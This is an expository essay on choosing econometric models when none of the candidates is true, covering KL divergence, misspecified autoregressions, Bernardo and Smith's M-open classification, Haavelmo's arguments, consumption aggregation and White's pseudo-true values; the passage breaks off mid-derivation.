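# Choosing economic models for prediction when none of the candidates is true

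## Models, candidates and the process that generates the data

In econometrics, the part of economics that applies statistics to economic data, model selection means choosing one statistical model from a list of several to estimate quantities, test hypotheses or make forecasts. The list might hold three equations for next quarter's inflation, or several thousand regressions that differ only in which variables they include. Bruce Hansen's *Challenges for Econometric Model Selection* (2005) notes that most formal treatments assume one model on the list is true, while econometricians in casual conversation call their models approximations. If the models are approximations, economists need to reconsider how they estimate, test and forecast.

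### Distributions and sets of distributions

The data-generating process, or DGP, is the actual probability distribution from which the observed data come. For a time series such as quarterly inflation, Hansen takes it to be the true distribution of this quarter's value given everything that came before, and he allows that distribution to change over time. Economists don't observe the DGP itself, only the one stretch of history it generated.

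A model is a set of probability distributions that someone proposes as a description of the data. *Model selection* (Dufour, 2007) defines it in nearly those words. Parameters usually index the set. For example, in one model each quarter's inflation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each pair $(\mu, \sigma^2)$ picks out one distribution, and the model is the set of all these distributions.

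The model is correctly specified if some value of its parameters yields the DGP, and misspecified otherwise. A bad estimate of $\mu$ therefore doesn't make the model false. More data will improve the estimate but won't fix misspecification.

The candidate set is the list of models among which the researcher chooses. Two candidates are nested when fixing some parameters of the larger one gives the smaller. For example, setting the oil coefficient to zero in a regression of inflation on unemployment and oil prices gives the regression on unemployment alone. The regression on unemployment alone and the regression on oil prices alone are non-nested because neither is a special case of the other. A long candidate set may still omit the data-generating process, as a set of a thousand linear regressions does when that process is nonlinear.

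### Measuring how far off a model is

The likelihood is the probability (for continuous data, the density) that a distribution in the model assigns to the observed data, treated as a function of the parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values that maximize it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product over many observations into a sum.

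The Kullback–Leibler divergence puts the same idea on the scale of the DGP. Write $f$ for the density of the DGP and $g$ for a density from the model. Then

$$KL(f,g)=\int f(y)\,\log\frac{f(y)}{g(y)}\,dy \;=\; E_f[\log f(y)]-E_f[\log g(y)],$$

where $E_f$ is the average over data from the DGP. It is the average log-likelihood lost by using $g$ in place of $f$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $g$ and $f$ are the same distribution. The right-hand form explains why anyone can use it without knowing $f$. The first term is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates needs only the second, the average log-likelihood of $g$, and a sample from the DGP gives an estimate of that.

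A forecaster who reports a single number usually wants the average of the squared prediction loss $(y-\hat y)^2$ to be small, where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat y$ is the forecast.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that each quarter has a 20% chance of being a recession, and that one candidate puts the chance at 10% while another puts it at 30%. Score a recession as 1 and any other quarter as 0, and let each candidate's probability be its forecast. Average squared loss is then $0.2\times0.8+0.1^2=0.17$ for both, a tie. The Kullback–Leibler divergences are

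$$0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}+0.8\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.9}\approx 0.044 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.8\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.7}\approx 0.026.$$

By this measure the 30% model is clearly closer, because log-likelihood heavily penalizes treating a fairly common event as rare. So the phrase "the best approximating model" is incomplete without a stated measure. The measures agree in one important case, when $f$ and $g$ are both normal with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The divergence is then the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. The lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) make the corresponding point for linear regression with a normal likelihood, where expected divergence reduces to expected squared prediction error.

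### A process that no finite autoregression matches

Two kinds of time-series model supply most of the small examples in this literature. An autoregressive model of order $k$, or AR($k$), predicts a series from its own last $k$ values:

$$y_t=b_1y_{t-1}+\dots+b_ky_{t-k}+e_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is a shock, a random term with mean zero that is unpredictable from the past, and $y_t$ is measured from its long-run average so that the equation needs no constant. In an AR(1) with $b_1=0.5$, if growth is two points above average this quarter, the forecast is one point above average for the next quarter and half a point for the quarter after that, and the gap keeps halving from there.

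A moving-average model of order one, or MA(1), has the form $y_t=e_t+\theta e_{t-1}$. This quarter's value is this quarter's shock plus $\theta$ times last quarter's shock. A shock such as a strike or a bad harvest affects the series in the quarter it occurs and in the next quarter, but not after that.

Hansen uses the pair to show what it is for a whole candidate set to be false. Let the DGP be an MA(1) and let the candidates be AR(0), AR(1), AR(2) and so on up to some largest order. Rearranging the MA(1) equation gives $e_t=y_t-\theta e_{t-1}$. The same rearrangement one quarter earlier gives $e_{t-1}=y_{t-1}-\theta e_{t-2}$. Substituting that in, and then repeating the step for $e_{t-2}$, $e_{t-3}$ and every earlier shock, leads to

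$$y_t=\theta y_{t-1}-\theta^2y_{t-2}+\theta^3y_{t-3}-\dots+e_t.$$

The substitution converges only if $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the result is an autoregression of infinite order. With $\theta=0.5$, its coefficients are 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on, halving in size each time but never reaching zero. Any AR($k$) sets all the coefficients after the $k$th to zero, so every candidate is false, however large $k$ is.

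For this DGP, we can calculate exactly how much forecast accuracy is lost by using a false model. Let the shocks have variance 1, so that a forecaster who knew the DGP and the whole past would have an average squared error of 1. The table gives the average squared error of the best possible forecast from $k$ lags.

| Lags used, $k$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.250 | 1.810 |
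| 1 | 1.050 | 1.362 |
| 2 | 1.012 | 1.215 |
| 4 | 1.001 | 1.102 |
| 10 | 1.000 (to three places) | 1.021 |

An AR(2) is false whether $\theta$ is 0.5 or 0.9, but it loses about 1% of forecast accuracy in the first case and over 20% in the second. Knowing that a model is misspecified is therefore little help in deciding whether to forecast with it. The table overstates how well the longer models would forecast from a short sample, because it takes their coefficients as known, and a forecaster would have to estimate them.

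Hansen also points out that whether an equation is true depends on what one assumes about its error term. For the MA(1) with $\theta=0.5$, the best one-lag forecast is $0.4\,y_{t-1}$. Its error is uncorrelated with $y_{t-1}$ but correlated with $y_{t-2}$, so it is partly predictable from the past. An AR(1) is therefore false here if it assumes that the error is unpredictable, but true if it assumes only that the error is uncorrelated with $y_{t-1}$. The weaker assumption holds for almost any series, because one can always choose the coefficient to make it hold. Hansen's view is that it shouldn't count as a model or an assumption at all. That seems right on the definition above, since it rules out hardly any distribution.

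### What the analyst believes about the list

In 1994 the Bayesian statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified model selection problems by how the analyst regards the set of candidate models, which they called $\mathcal{M}$. Bayesians express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as data arrive. The classification matters most for deciding whether it makes sense to give a model a probability.

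In an M-closed problem, the analyst believes that one of the candidates is the true model but doesn't know which. A probability of 0.3 for a candidate is then the chance that it is the true model. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, have trouble finding cases that literally fit this definition. Their example is a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the observations.

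An M-completed problem (many authors write M-complete) involves a further model outside the list of candidates. For example, a central-bank forecaster may have a large model that she trusts more than any other but that takes a weekend to run and an hour to explain. She wants a small model for everyday use. Bernardo and Smith call the large one her actual belief model, and she can judge each small candidate by how well it would predict data drawn from it. No candidate can beat the large model on this test. Under a log-likelihood score, each falls short by exactly its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the belief model, so her reason for using a small one has to be that it runs faster or is easier to explain. If the belief model is poor, her judgments of the candidates will be poor too.

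In an M-open problem, the forecaster doesn't think that any candidate is true, and she has no richer model to stand in for the truth. She may lack the time or competence to build one, or she may be convinced that any such model would describe future data badly. She therefore has to score the candidates against real observations, typically by cross-validation. She estimates each model on part of the data, predicts the part left out, and repeats this with different parts. Vehtari and Ojanen note that a modest sample may leave it quite uncertain whether one candidate really predicts better than another.

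*Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) summarises Bernardo and Smith's view that assigning probabilities to the candidates makes no sense outside the M-closed case. Practice is less strict. The survey *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a "perceived logical tension" in giving a prior probability to models one knows to be false, but proceeds on the assumption that the user is comfortable doing so.

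The meanings of these labels vary between papers. For Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, a true model exists in the M-complete case but is not on the list of candidates. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, say that the M-completed view abandons the idea of a true model and keeps only a reference model. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, reserve M-open for problems where one does not assume that any data-generating process exists. One of their examples is the complete works of Shakespeare as a string of letters, from which no analysis would let anyone generate a 155th sonnet.

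This last usage makes theory harder, because without a DGP there is no $f$ in the formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and no candidate can be called closer to the truth than another. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) therefore adopts the M-complete view as a working assumption, since large-sample results need a DGP. Writers on economics tend to call a problem M-closed if the candidate set contains the DGP and M-open if it does not. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* uses this division and judges M-open the more realistic setting for economic modelling. In this broad sense, Hansen's autoregressions are an M-open problem even though the DGP is definite.

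### Fitting the data and getting the economics wrong

So far, a false model has meant one that fails to match the distribution of the data. But economists often want to know something that the distribution alone doesn't determine, such as the effect of a policy. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026) distinguish two kinds of failure. Let $P$ be the distribution of the observable data and $\theta$ the economic quantity of interest (not the moving-average coefficient). They define an econometric model as a set of pairs $(\theta,P)$, which specifies which values of $\theta$ can go with which distributions. The statistical model is the set of distributions $P$ that appear in at least one pair.

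There is statistical misspecification when the true $P$ is outside the statistical model, so that no parameter value fits the data distribution. There is econometric misspecification when the true pair $(\theta,P)$ is outside the econometric model. Statistical misspecification implies econometric misspecification, since a distribution that appears in no pair can't appear in the true one. The converse fails. (All this presupposes that $\theta$ means something when the model is false. Andrews and colleagues think that it does for causal effects and welfare, and that it may not for a preference parameter that exists only inside one functional form.)

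In a simple example, a training programme would raise every worker's hourly wage by 2 pounds, from 30 to 32 for half of them and from 20 to 22 for the other half. Three quarters of the higher earners and one quarter of the lower earners attend. An economist sees only each worker's attendance and wage, and uses a model in which attendance is random, so that the average effect equals the difference in average wages. Attendees earn $0.75\times32+0.25\times22=29.5$ pounds on average and non-attendees earn $0.25\times30+0.75\times20=22.5$, so the economist estimates the effect at 7 pounds, when the true effect is 2.

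No test on these data could reveal the mistake. If attendance were random and the effect averaged 7 pounds, attendance and wages could have exactly the same distribution as they actually do. The statistical model therefore contains $P$, but the pair $(2,P)$ is outside the econometric model. Andrews and colleagues observe that with a yes-or-no treatment, the random-assignment model is consistent with essentially any distribution of the data. In their main example, the treatment varies continuously, as hours of training do, and its effect is proportional to the dose at a rate that differs from person to person. That model can be tested, because it requires the variance of the outcome to be a quadratic function of the dose. But random assignment can still fail in ways that distort the estimated effect and that no statistical test would detect.

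Whether the mistake matters depends on how the model is used. If workers keep choosing whether to train as they did before, 29.5 pounds is the right forecast for the average wage of next year's trainees, and the model's mistake does no harm. If the government makes the training compulsory, the average will be 27 pounds, but a forecaster who trusted the model would still predict 29.5.

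## Why no economic model is expected to be exactly true

Before looking at any data, many economists expect a model to be misspecified. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, advise treating every forecasting model as misspecified, because a model simple enough to estimate must greatly condense a complex process that may be changing. Several arguments support this advice, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

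### From exact laws to approximate distributions

The modern discussion starts with Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Economic theories of the time stated exact relations, such as a demand curve that gives the one quantity people will buy at each price. Haavelmo objected that the facts sooner or later contradict any such relation, so it is false. Defenders commonly replied that the fit was good enough, but that defence requires a rule, fixed in advance, for how large an error is too large, and the rule then becomes part of the theory. If a demand curve predicts sales of 100 units and its defender tolerates errors of up to 5, she really believes that sales will be between 95 and 105, which is either true or false. So for Haavelmo, an "almost true" theory stands in for a weaker theory. Even the weaker theory will sometimes fail, so he wanted theories to assign probabilities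 to outcomes.

This argument rules out exact equations but not probability models. If a model gives sales outside the band a 5% chance, one quarter outside the band doesn't contradict it. The claim that every candidate *distribution* is false needs further argument, and later writers do make that claim. The statistician George Box wrote in 1979, about statistical models, that all models are wrong but some are useful. Granger, King and White (1992), in *Comments on Testing Economic Theories and the Use of Model Selection Criteria*, define a model as an approximation to the mechanism that generates the variables, and note that they are assuming such a mechanism exists. Hansen adds that the mechanism is probably evolving, so any model with fixed parameters approximates something that keeps changing.

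### Three claims that sound alike

"No model is true" can mean that there is no true distribution, that there is one but it isn't among the candidates, or that one of the candidates is true but we can't tell which from the data.

Haavelmo gives some support to the view that there is no true model to find. He calls economic explanations "our own artificial inventions" and denies that they are hidden truths to be discovered. He also treats a whole sample of $n$ observations as a single draw from one $n$-dimensional distribution, and allows that the existence of this distribution may be "purely hypothetical". Economists have read him in very different ways, as Hoover (2012) points out in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Wit and Wisdom of Trygve Haavelmo*, takes the pragmatic reading and regards the data-generating process itself as a construct.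 This position is coherent, but its holders can't call models false on the usual grounds that the process is too complex to write down or keeps changing, because both reasons assume that the process exists.

Most economists who call their models false seem to mean that the true model is not among the candidates. Box gave an example of how badly this can mislead. A Bayesian compares three models and finds that their probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks almost certain, but a fourth model that nobody has thought of may be a thousand times more probable. Adding it would reduce the third model's probability to about 0.001. Comparing only the original three cannot show whether such a model exists.

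If the true model is on the list but nobody can tell which one it is, economists need more data or a different kind of data. Adding models to the list won't help.

### Too many causes and no known form

Campos, Ericsson and Hendry observe in *General-to-specific Modeling* (2005) that economies contain many millions of distinct variables, while an empirical model usually has between one and several hundred. Whether the omitted variables matter depends on what kind of influence they have, and Haavelmo distinguished two kinds. A factor's *potential* influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor moved by some standard amount. Its *factual* influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data comes from the factor's actual movements. Closing a country's main port might halve its imports, but in twenty years of data without a closure, the port has no factual influence.

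A short list of variables can therefore work well, provided that the omitted factors either have little potential influence or rarely move. Haavelmo says it would fail if there were a great many factors, each with a large potential influence and each usually still but subject to an occasional jump. Something would then be jumping nearly all the time, and no short list would hold for long. He didn't think that economies were like this. Economists who try to name the important factors run out of ideas quickly, he says, and many of the factors they do name turn out to have almost no factual influence. His optimism thus rests on factors that people have thought of and movements that have already happened, so it offers little assurance about a factor that hasn't moved yet, such as a port that has never closed.

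Leaving out a cause doesn't by itself make a model false. Let $y=x+z$, where $z$ is normal with mean zero and independent of $x$. An economist who doesn't know about $z$ and assumes that, given $x$, $y$ is normal with mean $x$ and some constant variance has a model that is exactly true. Having many causes is a problem only when the omitted ones are related to the included ones, or combine with them in a way the chosen equation doesn't allow for.

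A lot depends on the form of the equation, and theory gives little guidance on it. Theory may imply that demand falls as price rises without giving the shape of the curve. Hansen notes that it can rarely determine the distribution of the error term either. Granger and colleagues point out that an economist who wants to test whether a relation is a straight line has an immense number of possible curves to consider.

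Haavelmo worried less about an equation's form than about the number of variables, since adding terms to an equation lets it approximate almost any function. In one of his examples, demand depends on a good's price $p$ relative to the cost of living $P$, and an economist replaces $p/P$ with a straight-line approximation. Starting from $p=P=1$, the approximation is $1+(p-1)-(P-1)$. If $p$ stays at 1 and $P$ rises by 5%, the approximation gives 0.950 when the true ratio is 0.952, but if $P$ doubles, it gives zero when the true ratio is 0.5. Adding squares and cubes would help, but no finite sum of such terms equals $p/P$ exactly.

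This is a good reason to think that none of the candidate models is exactly true, though not a proof, since someone might happen to choose the exact form. Even if a model is false, its error could be tiny over the range that the data cover.

### Adding up over people and over time

The argument from aggregation is that even if a theory is exactly true of each person, the same equation is false for the published totals. This argument doesn't depend on a guess about how complicated the economy is. Granger and colleagues work through it for the theory of consumption that the economist Robert Hall published in 1978.

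A person plans her spending over the rest of her life to get the highest expected utility. She discounts future utility at a rate $\delta$, earns interest $r$ on her savings, and can't spend more than her assets and earnings allow. If her plan is the best one, she can't gain by shifting a little spending from this period to the next, which requires

$$E_t[u'(c_{t+1})]=\frac{1+\delta}{1+r}\,u'(c_t).$$

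Here $c_t$ is her consumption, $u'$ is marginal utility (the gain from a little more consumption), and $E_t$ is the expectation given everything she knows at time $t$. If $\delta=r$ and utility is a quadratic function of consumption, marginal utility is a straight line and the condition becomes

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+e_{t+1},$$

where nothing known at time $t$ helps to predict $e_{t+1}$. This is a random walk. A pay rise that she foresaw a year ago has already raised her spending, so only news can change it. (Hall himself described the random walk as a close approximation to what the theory implies.)

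The economist Luigi Ermini compared this with quarterly US spending on services and non-durable goods from 1947 to 1984. For the change in consumption he estimated

$$\Delta c_t=e_t+0.239\,e_{t-1}.$$

If consumption were a random walk from quarter to quarter, the moving-average coefficient would be zero. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit, rejected the random walk in favor of the moving-average model. Changes in consumption were partly predictable, so the theory seemed wrong.

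But a quarterly figure is a total for thirteen weeks of spending, and Working's *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (1960) had shown that the changes between successive averages of a random walk are correlated. Crawley's *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation* (2019) illustrates why with a household that earns a salary of \$50,000 until the middle of the second year, when the salary rises permanently to \$100,000. Its annual income is \$50,000, then \$75,000, then \$100,000, so a single pay rise appears in the annual data as two increases in a row.

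The size of the effect follows from the same idea. Suppose that consumption is a random walk at every instant, and that the shocks arriving in one quarter have total variance $\sigma^2$. A shock that arrives when a fraction $u$ of the quarter has passed affects only the remaining $1-u$. It therefore adds $1-u$ times its size to this quarter's average, and a further $u$ times its size to the next quarter's. Write $\Delta C_t$ for the change in the quarterly average. Adding up over all arrival times gives

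$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta C_t)=\sigma^2\left[\int_0^1(1-u)^2du+\int_0^1u^2du\right]=\tfrac23\sigma^2,$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta C_t,\Delta C_{t+1})=\sigma^2\int_0^1u(1-u)\,du=\tfrac16\sigma^2.$$

The correlation between one quarter's change and the next is $\frac16\div\frac23=0.25$. Changes two or more quarters apart are uncorrelated because no single shock contributes to both, so the changes have the autocorrelation pattern of an MA(1).

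The 0.25 that Granger and colleagues give as the moving-average coefficient is actually the first autocorrelation. An MA(1) with coefficient $\theta$ has a first autocorrelation of $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$, and setting this equal to 0.25 gives $\theta=2-\sqrt3\approx0.268$. Ermini's coefficient of 0.239 should therefore be compared with 0.268, which makes the match a little less close. The gap is still well within the coefficient's standard error, which is roughly 0.08 for about 150 quarterly changes by the usual large-sample formula $\sqrt{(1-\theta^2)/n}$.

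With a standard error that large, many other explanations are also possible. The table shows what several of them imply for quarterly data.

| How consumption behaves | First autocorrelation of quarterly changes | Moving-average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, one decision a quarter | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk, two decisions a quarter | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| Random walk, monthly decisions | 0.211 | 0.221 |
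| Random walk, weekly decisions | 0.248 | 0.265 |
| Random walk, continuous decisions | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| Monthly changes follow an MA(1) with coefficient −0.1 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Monthly changes follow an MA(1) with coefficient −0.2 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Ermini's estimate | 0.226 | 0.239 |

Every process in the table except the random walk with one decision a quarter is within about one standard error of the estimate. The two with negative monthly coefficients aren't random walks, because in them people partly undo each month's change the following month. Ermini pointed out in *Some New Evidence on the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (1989) that an averaged random walk and an averaged process of this second kind can generate the quarterly data equally well.

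A longer run of quarterly data wouldn't show which of these processes is right. They all imply an MA(1) for quarterly changes, and only its one coefficient could distinguish them. Weekly decisions with a slightly negative weekly coefficient can produce exactly the same quarterly coefficient, 0.221, as a monthly random walk. If the shocks are normal, the two processes then give quarterly changes the same distribution.

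Granger and colleagues use made-up numbers to show how all this might change a reader's degree of belief in the theory. Her belief starts at 0.5, drops to 0.3 when she learns that consumption changes are predictable, and rises to 0.6 when she learns of Working's result. I think the rise is generous, given how many rival processes fit. Granger and colleagues don't claim that the data confirm the theory either, and suggest that the theory may be too vague.

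In monthly data, Ermini found that changes in consumption fit an MA(1) with a negative coefficient. If people made decisions continuously and consumption were a random walk, averaging over the month would have made the coefficient positive. So, if the random walk is right, people must decide less often than once a month. Ermini (1993), in *Effects of Transitory Consumption and Temporal Aggregation on the Permanent Income Hypothesis*, later reconciled the monthly data with the broader theory that spending follows long-run income. He allowed for transitory consumption as well as averaging over time. A one-off purchase raises spending in one month and drops out in the next, so a decrease tends to follow an increase.

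Adding up consumption across people raises a separate difficulty. Hall's condition applies to each person's marginal utility, and unless utility is quadratic, total consumption doesn't determine the total of marginal utilities. Suppose marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption. Two households that consume 10 and 40 have the same total consumption as two that consume 25 each, but their marginal utilities add up to 0.125 rather than 0.08. Granger and colleagues conclude that, outside the quadratic case, economists can't test the theory with the readily available totals and would need data on individual households.

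Aggregation can make an equation that is true of each person false of the totals, but another model of the totals could still be true. For example, if each person's consumption were a continuous random walk with normal shocks, the MA(1) with a coefficient of $2-\sqrt3$ would be exactly true of the quarterly changes.

### Mismeasured data

Economists rarely observe the quantities in their theories. Haavelmo compares their position to testing the law for bodies falling in a vacuum against measurements of a stone dropped through air. A physicist would discard those measurements and do the experiment properly, but an economist often has to use figures that someone else collected for another purpose. Campos and colleagues add that statistical agencies revise the figures substantially and many important variables cannot be observed.

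Measurement error can make a model false of the published data even when it is true of what people do. Suppose consumption is a random walk, but the published figures contain an independent error each period with a tenth of the variance of the shocks to consumption. An overestimate this period makes the next measured change too low, so the measured changes have an autocorrelation of $-0.1/1.2\approx-0.08$ instead of the zero implied by a random walk.

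Measurement error is a weak reason to think that no model could be exactly true, because one could add the error to the model, and the enlarged model might then be true. Blaming the data also makes it too easy to protect a theory from bad results. Haavelmo calls it an empty phrase to say that the data are of the wrong kind, unless the economist can also describe the right kind and explain how, at least in principle, to get them.

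### Relations that change

An economic relation that depends on laws, technology or institutions may stop holding when they change. Haavelmo gives the example of a driver who measures precisely how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the accelerator. She could use this relation to drive at any speed she likes, but she would learn nothing from it about how the engine works. The relation would stop holding as soon as some part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo calls a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system.

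He gives an economic example as well, a simplified version of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates and prices. Prices rise when banks lend more than they receive in savings, and banks lend more than that when the interest rate is below a certain "normal" level. A high interest rate therefore pushes prices down. Now suppose that for some years the banks follow a policy of raising the rate whenever their lending exceeds savings. Write $X$ for the excess lending, $P$ for the price level and $\rho$ for the interest rate. Then

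$$\frac{dP}{dt}=kX,\qquad \frac{d\rho}{dt}=cX,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=\frac{k}{c}\,\frac{d\rho}{dt},$$

with $k$ and $c$ positive. While the policy lasts, prices and interest rates rise and fall together, and an equation that says so fits perfectly. Someone who used it to predict what would happen if the banks abandoned the policy and simply raised the rate would get the direction wrong.

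An economist can let a model change over time by allowing a coefficient to drift, so that each quarter's value is last quarter's plus a random step. Hansen argues that such a model is still fundamentally fixed, because the starting value and the variance of the steps are constants. If the economist also let the variance drift, the rule for that drift would be fixed.

Past changes in the economy support the expectation that a relation fitted to one period will probably fail in some later one, often when a forecaster most needs it. They don't show that no fixed rule could be true at any level. Haavelmo considered the statement "in economic life there are no constant laws" and judged it meaningless, or at any rate impossible to test, because however many relations economists try and see fail, there will be others they haven't tried.

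### Are there true models after all?

The econometrician David Hendry and his colleagues argue that any set of variables an economist picks has a true distribution. If the whole economy has a data-generating process (DGP), so does any subset of its variables. Averaging over all the other variables gives the subset's process, which Campos and colleagues call the *local DGP*.

For example, suppose that spending growth $y$ depends on credit conditions $z$, and that credit conditions are persistent:

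$$y_t=0.5z_t+e_t,\qquad z_t=0.8z_{t-1}+v_t,$$

where $e_t$ and $v_t$ are independent shocks. An economist has data on $y$ alone. Subtracting 0.8 times last quarter's $y$ from this quarter's gets rid of $z$:

$$y_t=0.8y_{t-1}+0.5v_t+e_t-0.8e_{t-1}.$$

This correctly describes how $y$ behaves but leaves out the cause. The effect of credit on spending can't be recovered from data on $y$ alone, because the 0.5 can't be separated from the size of the credit shocks. If credit conditions become less persistent, the 0.8 will change too, and someone looking only at $y$ won't be able to see why.

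For anyone who accepts that the economy has a DGP, this is a good answer to the claim that no true distribution exists, but it doesn't address the claim that the true one is missing from the list. The local DGP of ten real series might be far too complicated for anyone to write down or estimate. Campos and colleagues themselves say that empirical models aren't exact copies of the DGP and can at most capture the salient features of the local DGP.

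Another way to get a true model is to claim very little. A linear projection, the straight line that predicts $y$ from $x$ with the smallest average squared error, is true in the same weak sense as Hansen's AR(1), whose error need only be uncorrelated with last quarter's value. Such a model can remain true while its old coefficients predict badly. Let $y=x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line has a slope of 1. If $x$ moves to the range from 1 to 2, the best line has a slope of 3. The best line's error is uncorrelated with $x$ in both ranges, but anyone who kept using the old slope would have predicted badly. As in Haavelmo's remark about "almost true" theories, one can usually retreat to a weaker claim that is true, but that claim tells us less.

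Accounting identities are true too. Total spending on a good equals its price times the quantity bought. Haavelmo separates such definitions from technical relations and from relations that describe what people decide to do. If an economist calculates spending by multiplying price by quantity, no data can contradict the identity, and for the same reason she can't use it to predict how much people will buy. (If three agencies measured spending, price and quantity separately, errors would usually keep the numbers from satisfying the identity.) So not every restriction in an economic model is false, but a model with ten identities and one equation for behaviour is still false if that equation is.

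The statistician David Cox didn't find it helpful just to say that all models are wrong, because the word "model" already implies simplification and idealization. In *All Models Are False*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that if "false" only means "idealized", the slogan is trivially correct and we learn nothing from it about the case at hand. She goes further than Box and says that no useful model is true, since a model that included every detail would be useless for finding things out. For her, a model has to be adequate for a problem, which means that researchers can use it to reach true or approximately true answers and can tell how well they have checked them. The econometrician Aris Spanos sets a stricter condition, that the model's probabilistic assumptions hold for the data. Mayo also wonders why anyone would give a model any probability of being true other than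 zero.

Her example is a study by the statistician Jerzy Neyman of insect larvae in a field. Neyman began with the Poisson distribution, which would be right for the number of larvae in each plot if every larva were placed independently of the others. It fitted very badly. An expert on larvae explained that moths lay their eggs in batches and the larvae crawl slowly, so larvae from the same batch tend to be found near each other. Neyman devised a new distribution that allowed for these clusters and explained why the Poisson model had failed. He knew that the new distribution was also strictly false, but it was good enough for the pest-control problem he was working on, and the two false models had helped to establish that the larvae cluster.

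I find this convincing as a reply to someone who thinks a false model is worthless, but it depends on luck that economists don't always have. When the Poisson distribution failed in the field, Neyman could ask someone who had watched the larvae. Hall's random walk failed on quarterly data in much the same way, and that failure was informative too, but it pointed to several explanations. To choose between them, Ermini needed monthly data, and even those didn't settle whether people were deciding less than once a month or making one-off purchases.

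## What a false model estimates, and when a simpler one predicts better

Economists estimate models they believe to be false, so they need to know what they are estimating. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the answer econometricians now use. His answer also helps explain why a model further from the truth sometimes forecasts better than a closer one.

### Pseudo-true values

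White asked whether a maximum likelihood estimate still settles on some value as the sample grows, even if no distribution in the model is the true one, and whether that value means anything. (He credits Berk and Huber with having raised the first question earlier, independently of each other.)

In a large sample, the average log-likelihood of a parameter value $\beta$ is close to its expected value under the DGP, $E_f[\log g(y;\beta)]$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a constant minus that quantity, so the value that maximizes the likelihood gets closer and closer to the value that minimizes the divergence:

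$$\beta^*=\arg\min_\beta KL(f,g_\beta).$$

This is the pseudo-true value. If the model is correctly specified, it is simply the true value.

The moving average from earlier, $y_t=e_t+0.5e_{t-1}$ with normal shocks of variance 1, has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.5 between neighbouring quarters. For an autoregression with a normal likelihood, minimizing the divergence means minimizing the average squared forecast error, so the pseudo-true coefficient of the AR(1) is $0.5/1.25=0.4$. The pseudo-true coefficients are 0.476 and −0.190 for the AR(2), and 0.494, −0.235 and 0.094 for the AR(3). The coefficients of the exact infinite autoregression begin 0.5, −0.25, 0.125.

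The coefficient on last quarter's value is therefore 0.4, 0.476 or 0.494, depending on which other lags are in the equation. More data won't move the AR(1) estimate from 0.4 towards 0.5, because 0.4 is the best weight for a one-lag forecast.

Pseudo-true values also depend on where the data lie. Buja and colleagues stress in *Models as Approximations* that when a linear model is false, its slopes depend on the distribution of the regressors, as they did for the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$.

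With some kinds of misspecification, the estimate doesn't even converge to the best approximation, as Cosma Shalizi notes in a review of a later book by White. Suppose half the observations are close to −3 and half are close to 3, and the model is a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails) of fixed width and unknown centre. If the width parameter is 1, centres near −2.8 and 2.8 fit equally well, and better than any centre between them, so the estimate jumps from one to the other between samples.

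Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, extend White's idea to models that don't predict a single distribution. For example, if two supermarket chains are thinking of opening in a town with room for only one, the theory implies that one of them will enter, but not which. Several parameter values may then be equally close to the data, and they form a pseudo-true set. Kaido and Molinari acknowledge that one may question whether such a set is of interest, but reply that models are only approximations, so researchers often estimate pseudo-true sets in practice anyway.

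That describes practice fairly, but it doesn't show that the values are useful. They usually help with forecasting, because with a normal likelihood they give the smallest squared error that the model allows. But as the training example showed, they may not be useful for estimating the effect of a policy.

### Standard errors from a false model

The textbook standard error also assumes that the model is true. Let $Q$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at $\beta^*$, with its sign reversed. Let $\Omega$ be the variance of the *score*, which is the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at the same point. In a large sample of $n$ independent observations, the variance of the estimate is $V/n$, where

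$$V=Q^{-1}\,\Omega\,Q^{-1}.$$

Econometricians call this the sandwich formula because $\Omega$ lies between two copies of $Q^{-1}$. If the model is true, $\Omega$ equals $Q$, and $V$ reduces to the textbook $Q^{-1}$. White also used this equality to test for misspecification. If the estimates of $Q$ and $\Omega$ differ by more than chance would explain, the model is false.

With time series, $\Omega$ has to include the covariances between scores at different dates, and these matter in the moving-average example. The AR(1) with its pseudo-true coefficient has the error

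$$u_t=y_t-0.4y_{t-1}=e_t+0.1e_{t-1}-0.2e_{t-2}.$$

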